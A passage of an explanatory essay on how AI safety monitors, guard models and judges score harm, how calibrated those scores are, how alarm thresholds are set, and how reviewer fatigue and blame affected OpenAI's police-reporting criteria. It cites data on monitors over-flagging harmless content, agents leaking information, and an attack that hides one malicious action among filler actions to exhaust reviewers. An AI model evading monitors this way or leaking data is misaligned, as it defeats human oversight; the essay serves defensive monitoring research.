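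The highest-scoring sessions, which set off alarms, contribute less than a quarter of the total, although their scores are more than twice the true frequency. ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether a monitor overestimates or underestimates harm. And when harm is rare, a small gap can be a large relative error. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor gives every session a score of 0.05, which is 50 times the true frequency. Its ECE is 0.049, which is good by the standards of guard models, but an operator with a threshold of 0.048 would block every session.

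A classifier that can't rank anything, like the monitor that gave every session 0.3, can have an excellent ECE, so an ECE is informative only alongside a measure of discrimination. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, compared seven vision-language models with a constant guess of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in the training data. Unsafe examples made up 38.1% of one test set and 43.0% of the other, so the guess had ECEs of about 0.02 and 0.03. The models' average ECEs on the same sets were 0.11 and 0.16, even after the researchers averaged each score over 15 versions of the prompt.

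### Guard models on shared tests

Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, including their own, on public benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe texts best, scoring 94.1 out of 100 on a measure similar to the AUROC, against 92.7 for both WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard. But its average ECE was worse, at 0.138, compared with 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe study on another subject, found a similar pattern. The combination of signals that best predicted when a model would fall for a misleading shortcut in physics had the worst ECE, 0.171, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty had 0.091.

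Lek and colleagues argue that training a guard to predict a single word makes it more likely to rely on alarming phrases and become overconfident. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, the conventional guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty at one fragment. The explanation is plausible but not established. When they ran LLaDA-Guard as a conventional guard that predicts the verdict directly, it ranked texts less well, but they give no ECE for that version. LLaDA-Guard's advantage also varied, and on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers, Qwen3Guard had the lower ECE, 0.120 against 0.142.

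One of the benchmarks contains only harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so every mistake on it is a false alarm. WildGuard classified 77% of these prompts as harmless, with an ECE of 0.238, and LLaDA-Guard classified 88% as harmless, with an ECE of 0.151. Both overestimate harm, at least on these prompts.

General-purpose models can err in opposite directions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several of them the same prompt and about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Because the prompt was the same, the difference can't come from how cautious the models were told to be.

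OLMo also had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, at 0.127, despite missing over half of the harm. Llama had the highest, at 0.368. The models also output confidence ratings from 1 to 10, and for every model these ratings were better calibrated than the word probabilities.

Hu cut the calibration errors to between a third and a sixth of their original size with *temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds by one number fitted to labelled examples. This pulls scores towards 0.5 but never moves one across it. After scaling, Llama would still flag 85% of harmless items at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores would only be less extreme, which is appropriate because its verdicts are right 54% of the time.

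Fewer tests use a realistic share of harmful content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts, while four models flagged between 21% and 28%. When the examples in the prompt were contextual instead of prototypical, the same models flagged between 33% and 55%. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% throughout, so not every model over-flags heavily.

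### Reasoning and saturated scores

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one that reads images and text and writes about 238 tokens (words or word fragments) per case. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless cases, the guard's *recall*, the share of harmful cases it catches, fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

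This probably happens because the written reasoning already contains the conclusion. Once a model has written that a reply explains how to make a weapon, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow. The score then measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning rather than how well the evidence supports the verdict. An operator can't use a threshold to separate replies that all score 1. If more than 1% of harmless replies score 1, no threshold can catch the harmful replies with that score and keep the false alarm rate within the 1% limit.

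Running the guard several times and counting the verdicts would help only a little. When Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same text, the verdict changed in 2.5% of cases, so for most texts the share of "harmful" verdicts would also be close to zero or one.

The ECE doesn't reveal this problem. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, the ECE equals the error rate, so a saturated guard that is wrong in 9% of cases has about the same ECE as LLaDA-Guard.

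*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. Reasoning improved accuracy but could reduce recall at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. But reasoning doesn't always make scores worse. In Hu's tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, largely because it was right far more often.

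### Scores for unfinished replies

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives its score without reasoning. Its ECE was 0.043, or 0.015 after temperature scaling. It is fast enough to check a reply after every sentence as the reply appears. When used this way with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies. Each check is another chance for the score to cross the threshold, and a score that is well calibrated on finished replies may not be well calibrated on partial ones.

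In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a partial reply as the share of its completions that a judge model labels unsafe. After a model has written the first few tokens of a reply, they let it finish the reply 16 times. If the judge labels 4 of the 16 versions unsafe, the risk is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the probabilities the model gave to its possible next tokens.

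ProbGuard is the clearest case of a monitor whose output has the form of a probability, because its score refers to a defined event with a measurable frequency. Ten tokens into Qwen3-8B's replies to one set of prompts, ProbGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best of 13 alternatives, 0.169 for the model's own stated confidence and 0.638 for a simple probe. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, and the best ECE in eight.

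The comparison somewhat favored ProbGuard, which was trained on the same quantity that the test measured. Most of the alternatives were built to assess the text they are given, so when one of them gives a harmless opening a low score, that score may be correct for its task.

The accuracy of ProbGuard's targets also depends on the judge. On a test set labeled by the dataset's annotators, the judge that Huang and colleagues trained flagged 5.8% of safe responses. GPT-5 flagged 41%, Gemini 3 Pro 39% and DeepSeek-R1 49%. A monitor trained on GPT-5's verdicts could match them perfectly and still greatly overstate the harm that the annotators found.

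### Rewording the question or the answer

If a score is a probability of harm given the evidence, it shouldn't change when only the wording of the prompt changes. Weng, Li and Martin wrote 15 versions of a prompt, all with the same task and the same two labels. The standard deviation of an input's unsafe score across the versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and test set. The models most often misclassified the inputs whose scores varied most. For a typical prompt, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 18 to 34 percentage points.

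Averaging the 15 scores gave better probabilities than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and test set, as measured by the logarithmic penalty. The average is still not well calibrated, but it depends less on how any one prompt is worded.

Rewording the text under review can also change the score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model assigned a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Both are refusals, but the second contains the word "unsafe".

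The user's request can also affect a score that is supposed to cover only the reply. Lek and colleagues paired 250 safe replies with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe request raised Qwen3Guard's average score for the same replies by 0.39 and WildGuard's by 0.29. Scores from NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate instructions for judging requests and replies, barely changed.

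### Judges that see danger in refusals

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a wet bias among language-model judges. The paper examines how models give advice on subjects such as medicine and finance when some of their source documents are misleading. Small language models rated how dangerous each response was, and human annotators checked a sample of 194.

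| Rater | Responses rated dangerous | Multiple of the human rate | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 41% | 2.8 | 38% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 55% | 3.7 | 50% |
| 14-billion-parameter judge | 32% | 2.1 | 24% |
| Human annotators | 15% | | |

The paper's text also mentions overestimates of up to 6.0 times, but that figure seems to describe the responses of particular models, since the highest multiple for the whole sample is 3.7. The other figures in the table are consistent with one another and imply that about two thirds to four fifths of the judges' flags were false alarms.

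These multiples depend on how rare dangerous responses were in the sample. The table implies that the 14-billion-parameter judge caught about 77% of them. If half the sample had been dangerous and the judge's error rates on dangerous and safe responses had stayed the same, it would have rated about 51% of responses dangerous and looked almost unbiased.

According to Yu and colleagues, the judges' main mistake was to flag responses that discussed a risk but declined to give the harmful advice. A judge might do this because it favors false alarms over missed harms, or because it flags dangerous subjects without identifying what the response recommends. Some of the gap between the judges and the human annotators may also come from their instructions. The annotators' guidelines told them to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the response endorsed the dangerous action, but the judges' prompt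 contained no such rule.

The prompt asked the judges for a rating from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe) and didn't mention how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or more as dangerous. The judges clearly over-flagged, but nothing in the experiment connects this to the consequences of an error.

### Four causes of a score that is too high

*Saturation* pushes scores towards 0 and 1. It may turn 0.7 into 1 and 0.2 into 0, so it overstates the probability of harm only where the monitor already rates "unsafe" as more likely. An evaluator can detect saturation from the distribution of scores without labels, as Na did.

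A *training mix richer in harm than deployment* raises every score. As in the LLaDA-Guard example, if a monitor is calibrated on data that is half harmful but only 1 in 1,000 deployment sessions is harmful, its odds are 999 times too high, provided that harmful and harmless sessions otherwise look the same as before. Hu's benchmark is about half harmful, so even a score with an ECE of zero on it would not be safe to use as a probability in ordinary traffic. Developers can correct for the mix if they know the base rates of harm in both the training data and deployment.

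Confusing severity with likelihood raises the score of grave cases even when harm is improbable. The 0-to-3 scale that Yu and colleagues used makes this easy to do, because a response with a small chance of causing a death could reasonably get a 3. Some monitors measure severity on purpose. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) are meant to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake, and their scores were mostly lower than those of the GPT-4o judge used as the standard. If an operator read a probe's score as a probability of harm, and then lowered the threshold because the stakes were high, they would count the stakes twice.

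Of these causes, only a *penalty on misses* works like the rain forecasters' wet bias, because in both cases the seriousness of an error changes the reported number itself. Multiplying the training penalty for harmful examples by w leads the monitor to multiply the odds it would otherwise give by w.

Counting each harmful example ten times has the same effect on the ideal score as penalizing each missed one ten times as heavily. An outsider who sees only inflated scores therefore can't tell whether the training data had a high share of harmful examples or misses were penalized more. Even the developers' records may not make the reason for the weighting clear. *Auditing the Judge* used extra weight to deal with a rare class, and presumably not because one kind of mistake was worse.

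To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would have to vary the penalty while keeping the training data, the question and the test cases fixed. None of these calibration studies does this. Pinneri and Louizos come close, because they deliberately built caution into a score. They trained guards to give the same score to different phrasings of a response, so they had to choose that score. When the existing scores were spread evenly, they chose one slightly less safe than the middle. When a few phrasings scored much safer than the rest, they chose a clearly less safe score, and when a few scored much less safe, they chose one on the safer side.

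This cautious target gave better accuracy than the mean or the median, and the training as a whole reduced the ECE by up to 40%. The main comparison covers only accuracy and changes of verdict. It does not compare how far the cautious and median versions overstated harm, which would have measured the effect of the caution itself.

### Instructions about caution

An experimenter can change how cautious a prompted judge is without any training. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges apply strict and lenient versions of a safety policy to the same records of AI agents at work. Both versions covered the same risks, but the strict one might forbid "any violation" where the lenient one forbade only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Rewordings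 that kept the policy's meaning changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

The judges responded to the strictness of the policy, but they gave only verdicts, which don't show whether they raised their thresholds or lowered their estimates. They may also have left both unchanged and applied a narrower definition of a violation, as the lenient policy told them to.

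Better statistics can't fully separate changes in a model's probability estimates from changes in its alarm threshold. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that check reasoning for errors, using both correct and incorrect examples. After the models had seen an earlier episode of finding and repairing mistakes, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points and detection of real errors fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Measuring both rates allowed the researchers to distinguish leniency from a change in the models' ability to tell good reasoning from bad. The title attributes the leniency to the models' thresholds, but the verdicts would be the same if the thresholds had stayed fixed and the models had estimated lower probabilities of error.

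None of these studies of guard models, judges and probes recorded a monitor's probability for a fixed event while changing only how bad a miss would be. They therefore don't fill the gap already noted for language models in general, and it is still unknown whether safety monitors have a wet bias.

A study to fill this gap would need many wordings of each instruction. If rewording alone gives a score a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between one neutral prompt and one cautious prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.28, which could easily hide a real shift of 0.1 or be mistaken for one. Averaging over 15 wordings of each would reduce that to about 0.07 for a single case. Adding more cases would reduce it further, except for any part of a wording's effect that is the same in every case.

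## How an alarm threshold is set

Scores don't have to be probabilities to trigger alarms. The operator picks a cut-off, usually by minimising the expected loss from mistakes, capping the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, or flagging as many cases as reviewers have time to read. Minimising expected loss generally requires calibrated probabilities. The other two methods only need scores that rank cases well, so an operator who uses one of them might reasonably ask why the monitor's estimates need to be calibrated.

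### Three rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 sessions a day, of which 40 are harmful. The operator knows from its records how often sessions with each score turned out to be harmful.

| Score | Sessions | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Below 0.5 | 9,500 | 7 | 0.07% |

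The next table shows what each rule does with these scores if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. For simplicity, the cut-off can only fall between two rows.

| Rule | Cut-off | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | 0.7 | 27 | 173 | 433 |
| Flag at most 5% of harmless sessions | 0.5 | 33 | 467 | 607 |
| Review 50 sessions | 0.9 | 15 | 35 | 535 |

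To minimise cost, the operator flags every session whose probability of harm is at least 1/(1 + w), which is 0.048 here. The operator takes these probabilities from the last column of the first table, not from the scores. To meet the 5% cap, the operator needs only the scores of some harmless sessions, and sets the threshold at the level that 5% of them exceed. A review budget requires no labels, because the operator sorts the day's sessions and takes the top 50.

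The cap and the budget would still pick out the same sessions if the monitor multiplied all its odds by 4.3, as in the model of the Weather Channel, or distorted its scores in any other way that kept them in order. An operator can also minimise a weighted total of misses and false alarms without probabilities, by trying many cut-offs on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total. Kramár and colleagues did this for Gemini's probes. They first gave misses a weight of 1 and false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, then raised the weight on misses to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the probe they eventually selected, the change cut misses on short attack prompts from 17% to 9% and raised false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. They also tried hard limits on false alarms, but found the results confusing because the measure jumped whenever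 a probe crossed a limit.

### When costs or base rates change

A cap or a budget implies a figure for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, whether or not the operator knows it. In the example, the 5% cap flags sessions with a 2% chance of harm, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The 50-session budget leaves sessions with an 8% chance of harm unread, which makes sense only if a miss is at most 11.5 times as bad. Calculating either figure requires the probability estimates, not just the ranking.

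A fixed review limit or false-alarm cap doesn't adjust when harm becomes more or less common. If an attack campaign makes harmful sessions five times as common, but they otherwise look the same as before, the share of harmful sessions among those scoring 0.7 to 0.9 rises from 8% to about 30%, yet the reviewers still stop after the top 50. If harm instead falls to a fifth of its usual level, the 5% cap still produces 467 false alarms a day but catches only six or seven harmful sessions. An operator with calibrated estimates can multiply or divide each session's odds of being harmful by five and immediately see which sessions are worth flagging. With scores that only rank sessions, the operator first has to collect new labelled cases, and harmful ones are rare.

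The harm from a miss can also differ between sessions on the same day. Suppose one command has a 30% chance of destroying something worth 1 unit, and another has a 2% chance of destroying something worth 10. The expected losses are 0.3 and 0.2, so a reviewer with time for only one should read the first. If the monitor multiplies both odds by 4.3, the probabilities become 65% and 8%, and the expected losses become 0.65 and 0.81. The reviewer then wrongly reads the second command, although the monitor still ranks the two correctly by probability.

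Honest estimates would therefore be useful, but a score isn't a probability estimate just because it falls between 0 and 1. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that answer yes-or-no questions with a score, using four datasets on harmful prompts or agent behaviour and two on document search. Messoudi and Mansar set limits on the share of harmful cases among those a system lets through. If the scores were calibrated, letting through only cases that score below 0.15 would keep that share under 15%, because every such case would have less than a 15% chance of being harmful.

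When they relied on this reasoning, the share exceeded the limit in 105 of 250 combinations of model, dataset and limit, or 42%. When they used thresholds certified on labelled cases, it exceeded the limit in 12 of 153, or 7.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of certification, because the procedure returned no threshold in 129 combinations, presumably the harder ones. Some of the small excesses may be due to chance, but the largest, at 73 percentage points, can't be.

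Errors in the cautious direction also stopped many harmless prompts. On one dataset with a 15% limit, a threshold set by reading the scores of a model called Jev as probabilities let through 69% of harmless prompts. A certified threshold on the same scores let through 97% and stayed within the limit.

In these datasets, between 44% and 67% of the test cases belonged to the class the system was supposed to catch. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, an operator could let everything through and still meet a 5% limit of this kind. Anyone who copies the method needs a limit suited to their own base rate.

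### Why certification takes at least 59 cases

The number of harmless cases in the sample determines how strict a limit on false alarms an operator can support. The highest threshold the sample supports is the highest score in it. This threshold breaks a 5% limit on false alarms if more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it. That can happen only if every sampled case came from the lower-scoring 95%, and with m independent cases the probability of this is at most 0.95^m. This bound is 0.051 for 58 cases and 0.049 for 59, so an operator who wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit needs at least 59 harmless cases. At the same confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 cases and a 1% limit needs 299.

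A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores may be too high to catch much, but more cases allow a lower threshold. With 100 harmless cases, the method Gao used in an audit of activation monitors allows one to score above the threshold for a 5% limit and four for a 10% limit.

The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but without a usable threshold it never raised an alarm. Gao points out that its zero false alarms are therefore not a success.

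Even a properly certified threshold can fail. Gao's probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 successful attacks at the 5% setting and only four at the 10% setting. The audit's main monitors for the same tasks caught over half at the 10% setting, but they raised false alarms in 14 or 15 of 75 test tasks (18.7% to 20.0%). If the test tasks had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The tasks had evidently changed in a way that raised scores for harmless behavior. A monitor that read only text had as many false alarms as one that combined text with activations, so the problem wasn't limited to probes.

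A limit on the overall false alarm rate also doesn't limit the rate for each group of users. At the 5% setting, the text monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of tasks overall but in 14% of those involving Slack, the workplace chat service. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks, so the 14% is a rough figure.

For a strict cap on false alarms, the ranking has to be good among the highest-scoring harmless cases, which have little effect on AUROC. In another of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training the probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and a similar attempt aimed at the 5% setting made detection much worse.

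### One false-alarm rate over many checks

Most monitors check a session more than once. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 checks is 64%. Errors within one session are rarely independent, since whatever looks suspicious at step three probably still looks suspicious at step four. The rate per check therefore doesn't determine the rate per session, which for ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors always occurred together, to 50%, if no two ever occurred in the same session.

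An operator who wants at most 5% of harmless sessions to set off an alarm could limit each of ten independent checks to a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. It is better to take the highest score from each harmless session and set the threshold so that at most 5% of those scores exceed it, because this accounts for any overlap between the checks' errors.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's two-stage monitor, a session with 100 independent checks would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. When the monitor blocks a command, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Most false alarms therefore lead to just one retry, because the system calls in a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

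*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for catching agents as they leak information, and compares a threshold for single calls with a stricter one for whole episodes. When the researchers set the single-call threshold to flag 5% of calls in harmless control runs, the probe caught most of the leaking calls, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. That may be good enough to prompt further review. The stricter threshold is better suited to halting an agent because it flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. The operator also has to set it on fresh episodes, because a threshold set on the probe's training episodes didn't carry over to new ones.

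### Risk-controlled thresholds

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a general way to set a threshold for a monitor that checks an output repeatedly as a model writes it. It works as follows:

1. At each step, a second model scores how safe the output looks so far.
2. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a threshold, λ.
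3. The operator collects finished outputs of the kind that the monitor will meet and labels each one safe or unsafe.
4. For each possible λ, the operator counts how many of the safe outputs would have set off an alarm at any step.
5. The operator picks the highest λ that keeps false alarms within the chosen limit, after a correction for the size of the sample.

Step 4 counts whole outputs, so the compounding of false alarms is already in the figure. There are two possible corrections in step 5. The milder one, *conformal risk control*, requires that

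(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe outputs, k is the number that set off an alarm and ε is the limit. With 100 safe outputs and a 5% limit, k can be at most 4. The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate averages no more than 5% over all the samples that the operator might have drawn. A particular sample can be unlucky. By Gao's calculation, when four of 100 harmless cases fall beyond the threshold, the true rate could be as high as 8.9%.

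The stricter correction puts an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and requires that bound to be within the limit. The guarantee then holds for all but a small chosen fraction of samples, such as 5%. This makes the threshold more conservative, so the monitor catches less harm. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this version when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are plenty of labelled cases.

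Both versions require correct labels and future outputs that come from the same source as the sample, but they don't require calibrated safety scores. A limit on false alarms still holds if only the base rate changes, because it concerns only safe outputs, but it can fail if safe outputs start to look different, as apparently happened in Gao's test. A guarantee about misses is particularly hard to carry over from old attacks to new ones, because people trying to get past a monitor adapt to it.

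In the experiments, both versions kept false alarms within the limit on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The share of bad outputs they caught depended on the scores. They caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in one dataset using scores from a model trained to spot harm word by word, but less than 80% in another using Llama Guard, a general guard model. On mathematical solutions with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to around 50% when the scores came from the word probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions instead of a dedicated checking model.

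An operator who cares more about misses can cap misses instead, by labelling unsafe outputs and choosing the lowest λ that satisfies the limit. That threshold then determines how many false alarms occur. When Schirmer and colleagues did this, tight limits on misses produced many false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better signal.

### What reviewers can absorb

These calculations all assume that the person reading the alarms is as reliable on the five-hundredth as on the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as reviews add up. A guard scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and any action above the threshold went to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with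 each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let more danger through than escalating 64% to 72% of actions. But when Turan ignored fatigue and counted the worst misses as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

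Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't fit it to real people, so the simulation shows what this kind of fatigue would do but doesn't show that reviewers have it. In the simulation, attackers can exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless filler actions. When the policy escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 fillers gave the attack a 40% chance of success. The attack needed about 100 fillers to have any chance against a policy that escalated 26%.

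Turan's study also reports disagreement between reviewers, though the reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Their overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If human reviewers differ as much, whether an escalated action goes ahead will depend heavily on who reviews it.

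Evidence from real reviewers is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. The researchers lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they didn't measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

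According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They evidently still use their judgement when a question seems worth the effort. Most real requests are harmless, so the high approval rate for commands is weaker evidence of inattention than Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received over a million computer reminders about things like vaccines and overdue tests. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. Acceptance fell by a further 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. But the number of patients or visits made no detectable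 difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. These results are more consistent with reviewers discounting uninformative alerts than with reviewers wearing out after a fixed number. However, the study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss some of the reminders.

The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Staff in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off.

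Air traffic controllers seem to cope much better with false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the warning came, so they were clearly watching the traffic themselves. By contrast, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that student pilots complied less with a cockpit warning system as it became more prone to false alarms, and their performance on a simulated flying task improved.

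A reviewer who opens a flagged AI session without having followed it is probably more like the student pilots than the controllers. The same is probably true of outside investigators, who can receive more reports from AI platforms than they have time to read. For both groups, time spent on a false alarm can mean that they miss a harmful case or don't read it properly. When the queue is full, this can be far worse than losing the few minutes a review takes, and the alarm threshold should rise accordingly.

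An operator can measure the effect instead of assuming a fatigue curve, by planting known harmful sessions in the queue and varying the number of alarms around them. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted sessions at 50 alarms a day but only 40% at 200, the extra alarms help reviewers catch more harmful sessions only if they bring more than 2.25 times as many into the queue.

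## How blame has changed AI platforms' reports to the authorities

When a platform reports a user to the police, a false alarm can send officers to the home of someone who would not have hurt anyone. A missed threat can end in deaths, and ministers and journalists then ask why the company didn't report the user. Two companies recently changed what they report under such pressure. OpenAI loosened its criteria for telling the police about possible violence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent American investigators many more reports of adults approaching children after Congress widened the duty to report and raised the fines. Neither case contains evidence that a classifier's probabilities went up.

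### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

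OpenAI employees had disagreed about the account. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some saw an intent to commit real violence and several urged senior leaders to alert the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canadian ministers that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

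Banning a user without calling the police can be consistent, because someone wrongly reported may face armed officers, which is much worse than losing access to a chatbot. Suppose that failing to act on a real threat is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken ban, but only 50 times as bad as a mistaken report. The platform should then ban a user when the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%, and report the user when it is above about 2%. A user with a 1% chance of attacking someone should therefore be banned but not reported.

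OpenAI has not published a probability for the account. Its reviewers may have underestimated the danger, or they may have judged it correctly and applied a high threshold. The word "imminent" makes it harder to tell which, because the killings came about eight months after the ban. A reviewer who thought in June that an attack within weeks was very unlikely would have been right.

### Estimate, threshold or definition

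After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that such companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to Global News.

O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting in Ottawa. She wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria "more flexible", because a user who is planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account if it discovered the account today. She gave no date for the change, but said OpenAI had begun consulting outside experts on its criteria several months earlier, so anger over Tumbler Ridge can't explain all of the change.

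In the letter, O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting violence, but she didn't commit the company to lowering them.

The official standard hardly changed. Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* quotes the standard OpenAI applied to the account as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI says it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But OpenAI has loosened its rules on what evidence reviewers need to decide that a case meets the standard.

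That could be a change of definition. If OpenAI used to ask whether a user had a concrete plan, and now asks whether the user might attack someone, it is estimating the chance of a broader event. Reviewers might give the account a 1% chance of the first and 3% of the second. With a 2% threshold, they would refer the account only under the second definition, although their view of the user hasn't changed.

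The change could also be a lower threshold. If reviewers were always judging whether a user would attack someone, and they consider users who name no target less likely to do so, then referring those users means acting at a lower probability. Or the estimate itself may have risen for a good reason. OpenAI's mental health and behavioural experts may have taught its reviewers that people who never mention a plan carry out attacks more often than the reviewers had assumed.

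A change of definition or threshold seems the more likely explanation, because O'Leary described new criteria and said they would reverse the decision on the same account. However, nobody at OpenAI can now judge that account without knowing what its owner did, so her statement is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a similar account when they don't know what its owner will do.

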